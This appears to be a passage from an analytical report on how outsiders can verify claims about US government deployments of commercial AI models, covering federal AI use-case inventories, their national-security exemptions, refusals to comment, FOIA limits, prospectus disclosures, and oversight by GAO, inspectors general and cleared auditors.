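The exclusions cover most of the deployments companies advertise as national security work. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish a list. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military and nuclear security work. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a tool for the agency, the tool already influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to put it into operation. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first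 Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) explains that OMB left AI in national security systems to Pentagon guidance. That guidance can govern how officials use a model without requiring them to tell the public.

### Why Claude was missing from the Treasury's list

The Treasury's 2025 list did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 Treasury engineers used Anthropic's products to write code. The omission may not have broken the rules, because OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively instead of one by one, and "generating code using AI" is among them.

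Agencies report these common uses on a separate form. One example is *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) from OSHRC, a small agency that hears workplace safety disputes. The form has columns for the name of the commercial product and the approximate number of licences or users. OSHRC reported using Microsoft 365 apps to edit images, with "1-100" licences or users. If the Treasury had filled in the form the same way, its engineers' use of AI would have appeared as one line naming Anthropic's product.

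The Treasury may have named only its main coding tool, its engineers may have started using Claude after the department compiled the list, or the department may have made a mistake. Whatever the reason, anyone who searches only the individual entries will miss some of the most common uses of commercial models.

### What the totals count

Agencies across the government reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. Both calculations are right because there are two counts for 2024. Government Executive started from the first count of 1,757, and the lower figure fits the updated count of 2,133, which includes agencies that reported late.

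Neither percentage measures growth in the use of AI. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase over the updated 2024 count. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI hadn't changed much and that it had begun to report research projects it used to leave out. Some entries are also duplicates. According to the think tank CFR, DOE listed one AI word processor three times in 2024.

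Government Executive found Claude named 25 times, mostly by the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. This count is a poor measure of how many people used Claude, because a chatbot that NASA's Langley Research Center had only planned counts the same as the State Department's StateChat, which had thousands of users. An anonymous source told FedScoop that StateChat ran partly on Claude.

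The next inventories should show which agencies stopped using Claude after President Trump's order of February 2026. If OMB keeps its 2025 rules, agencies that have dropped a use they listed in 2025 must report it as retired in the following year's list. However, FedScoop reported that the FBI's 2023 entry for Amazon's Rekognition, a facial recognition product, was missing from the Justice Department's 2024 list. Some agencies also don't keep the permanent ID numbers that would let readers follow an entry from year to year.

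### DOE's inventory and the weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy (DOE) reported 340 AI uses for 2025, more than four times as many as the year before. The *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* offers two spreadsheets, a full list and a consolidated list with estimated licence counts. The second could help to check claims about access, but its counts cover the whole department and don't show how many of the licences are at Livermore.

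At least one entry concerns NNSA directly. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* describes a Dataminr tool that gives DOE information about incidents near NNSA sites and other department locations. According to the entry, DOE has used the tool since January 2025 "in place of a large team". The entry contains nothing about how the department limits the risks. It is good evidence of a named task in the nuclear weapons complex, but the task is to monitor incidents outside the sites, and the entry as reported doesn't mention a frontier model.

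The inventories revealed the Claude pilot at Idaho National Laboratory, but the public evidence for the Livermore deployment comes from other sources. The legal definition of an agency may be one reason for the difference.

OMB's inventory rules take that definition from a records law. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, reproduces the definition, which excludes "government-owned contractor-operated facilities engaged in national defense research and production". Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all fit that description, so DOE could argue that a laboratory's own chatbot licences don't belong in the inventory. But OMB also tells agencies to list AI that a third party buys or develops for them, and a contractor runs Livermore for DOE.

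The table applies the 2025 rules to deployments from earlier sections.

| Deployment | Must an agency list it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for coding at the Treasury | Yes, at least collectively | Code generation is on OMB's list of common uses |
| Claude pilot at Idaho National Laboratory | Apparently, since DOE listed it | Pilots count, and DOE did not treat it as exempt |
| Claude for Enterprise at Livermore | Unclear | A contractor runs the site and does defence research there |
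| OpenAI models on Venado | Almost certainly not | Venado handles classified weapons work |
| Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | No | The Pentagon is exempt |

Absence from DOE's list would therefore be fairly good evidence against an ordinary pilot at DOE headquarters, but almost no evidence about Venado.

The Department of Energy also relies on its offices to report honestly. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a yearly request to every part of the department, software that checks the replies for errors, and a review at headquarters. Such a review can find an empty field or a missing date, but it is less likely to find a tool that an office never mentioned.

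The same plan, dated October 2025, said that staff could not use advanced AI tools from leading cloud companies because FedRAMP authorization was still pending for many of them. Three months earlier, Anthropic had announced access for Livermore's entire workforce. Both statements can be true if the plan describes federal staff and the laboratory's contractor made its own decision. A statement about "DOE" may therefore not apply to a DOE laboratory.

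Officials can be more open about tools they built themselves. In July 2026, a DOE official said the department's AI platform Joulix, which includes a chatbot called EnerGPT, had 21,000 users, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects $74M in annual savings from new AI and data tools* (2026). That is more than Anthropic reported for Livermore, and the figure comes from the customer. But the official didn't define "users" in the reported remarks, so the figure could count accounts rather than active users, and some users may use Joulix for something other than the chatbot.

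### Why officials refuse to comment

Restricted Data stays classified even after somebody publishes it, so people with access may not confirm published statements about it. They may not deny false statements either, because denying only the false ones would reveal which ones are true.

If a published claim is as likely to be true as false, and officials never confirm true claims, then how much readers can learn from a refusal to comment depends on how often officials deny false ones.

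| Share of false claims that officials deny | Chance that the claim is true after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

In the first row, officials refuse to comment every time, so a refusal is not evidence either way. In the third, they refuse to comment on all the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, so a refusal is ten times as likely when the claim is true. A foreign intelligence service could use that pattern to separate true claims from false ones. The policy therefore protects secrets only if officials follow it consistently.

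Laboratories also decline to discuss matters that the nuclear rule does not cover. Los Alamos publicly named the OpenAI model on a classified machine, so the mere presence of a commercial model is evidently not Restricted Data. When DOE does not discuss an ordinary software licence, it may be following its lawyers' advice, protecting a supplier's prices or missing a reporter's deadline. In March 2026, DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about removing Claude, and neither did four other departments, including Labor and the Interior, which have no nuclear weapons programs.

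If an agency normally answers a question and suddenly stops, its silence may be informative. But an outsider would need a record of the agency's earlier answers, and even then a lawsuit or a new press officer could explain the change.

### Review before publication and publicity clauses

Staff who work with Restricted Data must have their writing on related subjects reviewed before they publish it. The reviewer looks for secrets, so an announcement that passes may still be exaggerated. For example, a claim that 10,000 people use a chatbot reveals no weapons information whether it's true or false. Reviewers also remove true details without marking the cuts, so readers can't tell whether a vague sentence was vague from the start.

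Companies are also limited in what they can disclose. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause has long barred contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract without the contracting officer's approval, with exceptions for material that is already public and for some basic research. OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which falls outside the standard procurement rules, so its disclosure terms may differ.

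These clauses make company announcements somewhat more reliable, because the customer has had a chance to correct mistakes, but also less independent. If the Pentagon approved a supplier's press release, a Pentagon spokesperson who later repeats it isn't a second source. A company allowed to announce a contract may also not be allowed to correct a newspaper that overstates it.

A separate rule stops companies from advertising their facility clearances. Together, the restrictions make approved good news more likely to be published than bad news. The supplier and the customer both gain from announcing that a model has been delivered, but the supplier would probably need permission to announce that hardly anyone uses it.

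### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon's AI contracts this way, after a lawsuit. Three of the act's nine exemptions matter most here. They let an agency withhold properly classified information, information protected by another law (including Restricted Data), and confidential business information.

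The business exemption is broad. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to show that publication would seriously harm its business. The price of a licence, or a usage report that a supplier sends to its customer, could qualify even if it contains no secrets.

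An agency may also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA used to try to raise a Soviet submarine in 1974. If someone asked the NSA for its Mythos usage logs, it could refuse to say whether such logs exist. Like a refusal to comment, that answer would be the same whether or not the NSA used the model.

Requests to the weapons laboratories may also fail because DOE's standard contract with the companies that run them treats many purchasing records as the companies' property. If Livermore's operator bought Claude, requesters may be unable to obtain its contract with Anthropic.

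Some records may not exist when someone asks for them. New National Archives guidance lets employees use AI for "personal convenience" without following the usual recordkeeping rules, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). The Archives set no "one size fits all" rule, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026).

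There is a reasonable case for this exemption. Asking a chatbot to define a word is similar to looking it up in a dictionary, which agencies don't report. But the boundary is hard to draw when an employee asks the chatbot to summarize evidence for a decision. A broad reading of "personal convenience" would also remove much of the evidence of everyday use.

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, approved in December 2025, warns staff that prompts and answers may be federal records and open to public requests. The policy does not apply to AI in national security systems or to most research. An outsider therefore has a better chance of obtaining an office worker's prompts than a weapons designer's.

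### What Anthropic had to tell investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Roughly 94 of its about 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in a prospectus, so it is normally a more reliable source than a press release.

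Anthropic told investors about the president's order and the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk. It warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result.

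These warnings are good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the dispute serious enough to mention, but poor evidence of actual losses. A company protects itself from lawsuits by warning about everything that might go wrong, so a prospectus tends to overstate the risks. The phrase "may experience" would be accurate even if the company had lost only a handful of customers.

The filing also shows that a deployment can stop suddenly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored the models. A customer that had announced its use of Fable 5 in early June might have had no access a few weeks later.

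A securities rule forbids companies to include classified information in a prospectus, so a prospectus is unlikely to list laboratories, secret networks or missions. A deployment may exist even if the prospectus doesn't mention it. Much unclassified government work is also too small to require separate disclosure. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that threshold is $1 billion. The Pentagon's first recorded commitment to Anthropic, just under $2 million, would be about 0.02% of such a company's revenue.

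The largest suppliers are also far below the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million ceiling of Google's award in one year, that would have equaled less than 0.06% of Alphabet's revenue.

### Voluntary reports and the reach of AI laws

AI companies publish more about their models than about their government customers. OpenAI has published parts of its Pentagon contract, which is more than Google has done for its classified agreement. But voluntary reporting is selective, and a company can stop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

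For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and the researchers found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release. The index is useful for comparing companies' general disclosure habits, but it was not designed to verify military deployments. A company's score can neither confirm nor rule out a claim that its model, such as xAI's Grok, was running on a classified network.

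The government's testing of new models is also partly voluntary. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in a programme to test them, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). It would therefore be hard to disprove a company's claim that the NSA had tested its model.

State and European laws do little to fill the gap. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models. It lets them remove details to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A report under this law might describe the model the Pentagon bought but need not describe how the Pentagon uses it.

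The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A model that a company also sells to ordinary European customers still falls under the act, and the company must document it. Europeans may therefore learn how a developer trained and tested the public version, but the act does not cover the copy on a military network.

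### Who can look inside

Congressional committees have the broadest access. The armed services and intelligence committees can question officials in closed hearings, and some of their staff have clearances. They also help set the agencies' budgets, which gives officials a strong reason to answer. But members have to know what to ask, and the party that controls a committee may not want to embarrass a president from the same party. The public sees only what the committees release, such as Stanley's written testimony on GenAI.mil.

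Defence law also requires the Pentagon to report each year until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify the defence committees when it changes its policy on them. These duties would not necessarily cover the use of Grok in the Iran war or Claude on the Maven Smart System, because a model that ranks targets for a human commander can influence a strike without being an autonomous weapon.

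Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates for Congress, and some of its staff have clearances. It often issues a secret report together with a public version that leaves out the sensitive parts. In a review of generative AI at 12 agencies, GAO examined the inventories that 11 of them had submitted to OMB. It left the Pentagon out of that part of the review because the Pentagon is exempt from some of the reporting rules. The exemption limited the review, but GAO could still examine the Pentagon in other ways. In 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, not including classified ones.

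Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and can compare an inventory with what staff actually do. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed better classifications for its high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The classification matters because OMB requires more information about high-impact uses, including whether anyone tested the system before deployment. FedScoop reported that several agencies removed the label from some uses around the April 2026 deadline for managing the risks of high-impact uses. The agencies may have had good reasons, but only someone with access to the systems could tell.

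The Pentagon's inspector general could audit GenAI.mil's user numbers without seeing any secret plans. The inspector general's authority is weaker on classified networks, because the defense secretary can stop an audit that needs sensitive operational or intelligence information if he explains the decision to Congress. Inspectors general also face some political risk. President Trump dismissed those at the Pentagon and DOE, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

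A less obvious candidate is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), a small independent agency that advises DOE on safety at nuclear weapons sites and publishes reports on them. DNFSB's *AI Use Case Annual Inventory* (2025) reports that the board itself had no AI uses, which is not evidence about AI use at the sites it oversees. Its staff could ask Livermore which model was helping with the safety analysis for the lab's plutonium complex and how experts check the answers. But the board's remit is safety, so a chatbot that helps with warhead calculations would mostly fall outside it.

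Judges can read secret evidence in private, but only when a case requires it. The Anthropic lawsuits showed that a dispute can reveal a lot, but also that courts leave open questions they don't need to decide.

### Auditors with clearances

Congress could ask auditors to check deployment claims regularly rather than wait for a scandal or a lawsuit. Auditors with security clearances could compare a company's announcement with the authorization, the account list and the usage log, and publish a short finding. They could establish how many people used a model in a given month without reading any prompts.

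Such audits need reliable logs. Dia Adams, who chairs the board of a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that AI in emergency services should have "mandatory transparent audit trails". The Department of Energy already requires many of its AI suppliers to keep audit logs, under a letter to its contracting officers. However, the requirement is weakest where outsiders can see the least, because the letter does not yet apply to the contracts under which companies run the national laboratories and only encourages compliance for national security systems.

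The main objection to having cleared reviewers check these claims is that the public would still have to trust the reviewers. The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them, and many people with the right experience have worked for the agencies or their contractors. Each new person with access also adds some risk of a leak. Giving the job to GAO would partly address these concerns, since it already has cleared staff, reports to Congress and has no AI contract to protect. A private firm might know more about the technology, but FedRAMP's experience with assessors whom the companies pay is a reason not to let suppliers choose their own reviewers.

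### Unclassified summaries

Agencies could also publish a few figures about their secret systems each year. The intelligence agencies already do this for some surveillance. For 2023, they reported about 270,000 foreign targets under one of their main legal powers, without naming any. The forms for common AI uses are an even simpler model, because they report the number of users in broad ranges.

For Venado, a summary might state that a commercial language model was running on 30 September, and that between 101 and 1,000 people had used it in a typical month. This would answer several questions that Los Alamos's announcements leave open, and would reveal much less than the laboratory has already published about the machine's hardware.

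The case against disclosure is stronger for military networks. A sudden rise in use at one command could reveal that it was planning an operation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) also notes that an adversary can piece together sensitive information from material that officials have declassified bit by bit. These risks are a reason to publish totals for the whole department instead of separate figures for each command.

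Officials also tend to keep too much secret. If they classify a harmless user count by default, for example, a summary will omit it needlessly. In the memo that launched the pilot, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and delay the release of important information. The Pentagon plans to test AI tools to reduce these problems, but it did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the tools use.

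Without an audit, a summary is just another unverified official claim. An agency could report only a busy month or count everyone with an account as a user, as some officials seem to have done with GenAI.mil. The two proposals therefore work better together, with the agency publishing the figures and GAO checking them against the logs. A six-month delay in publication would make the figures less useful to an adversary, but also too old to show which model a network is running today.
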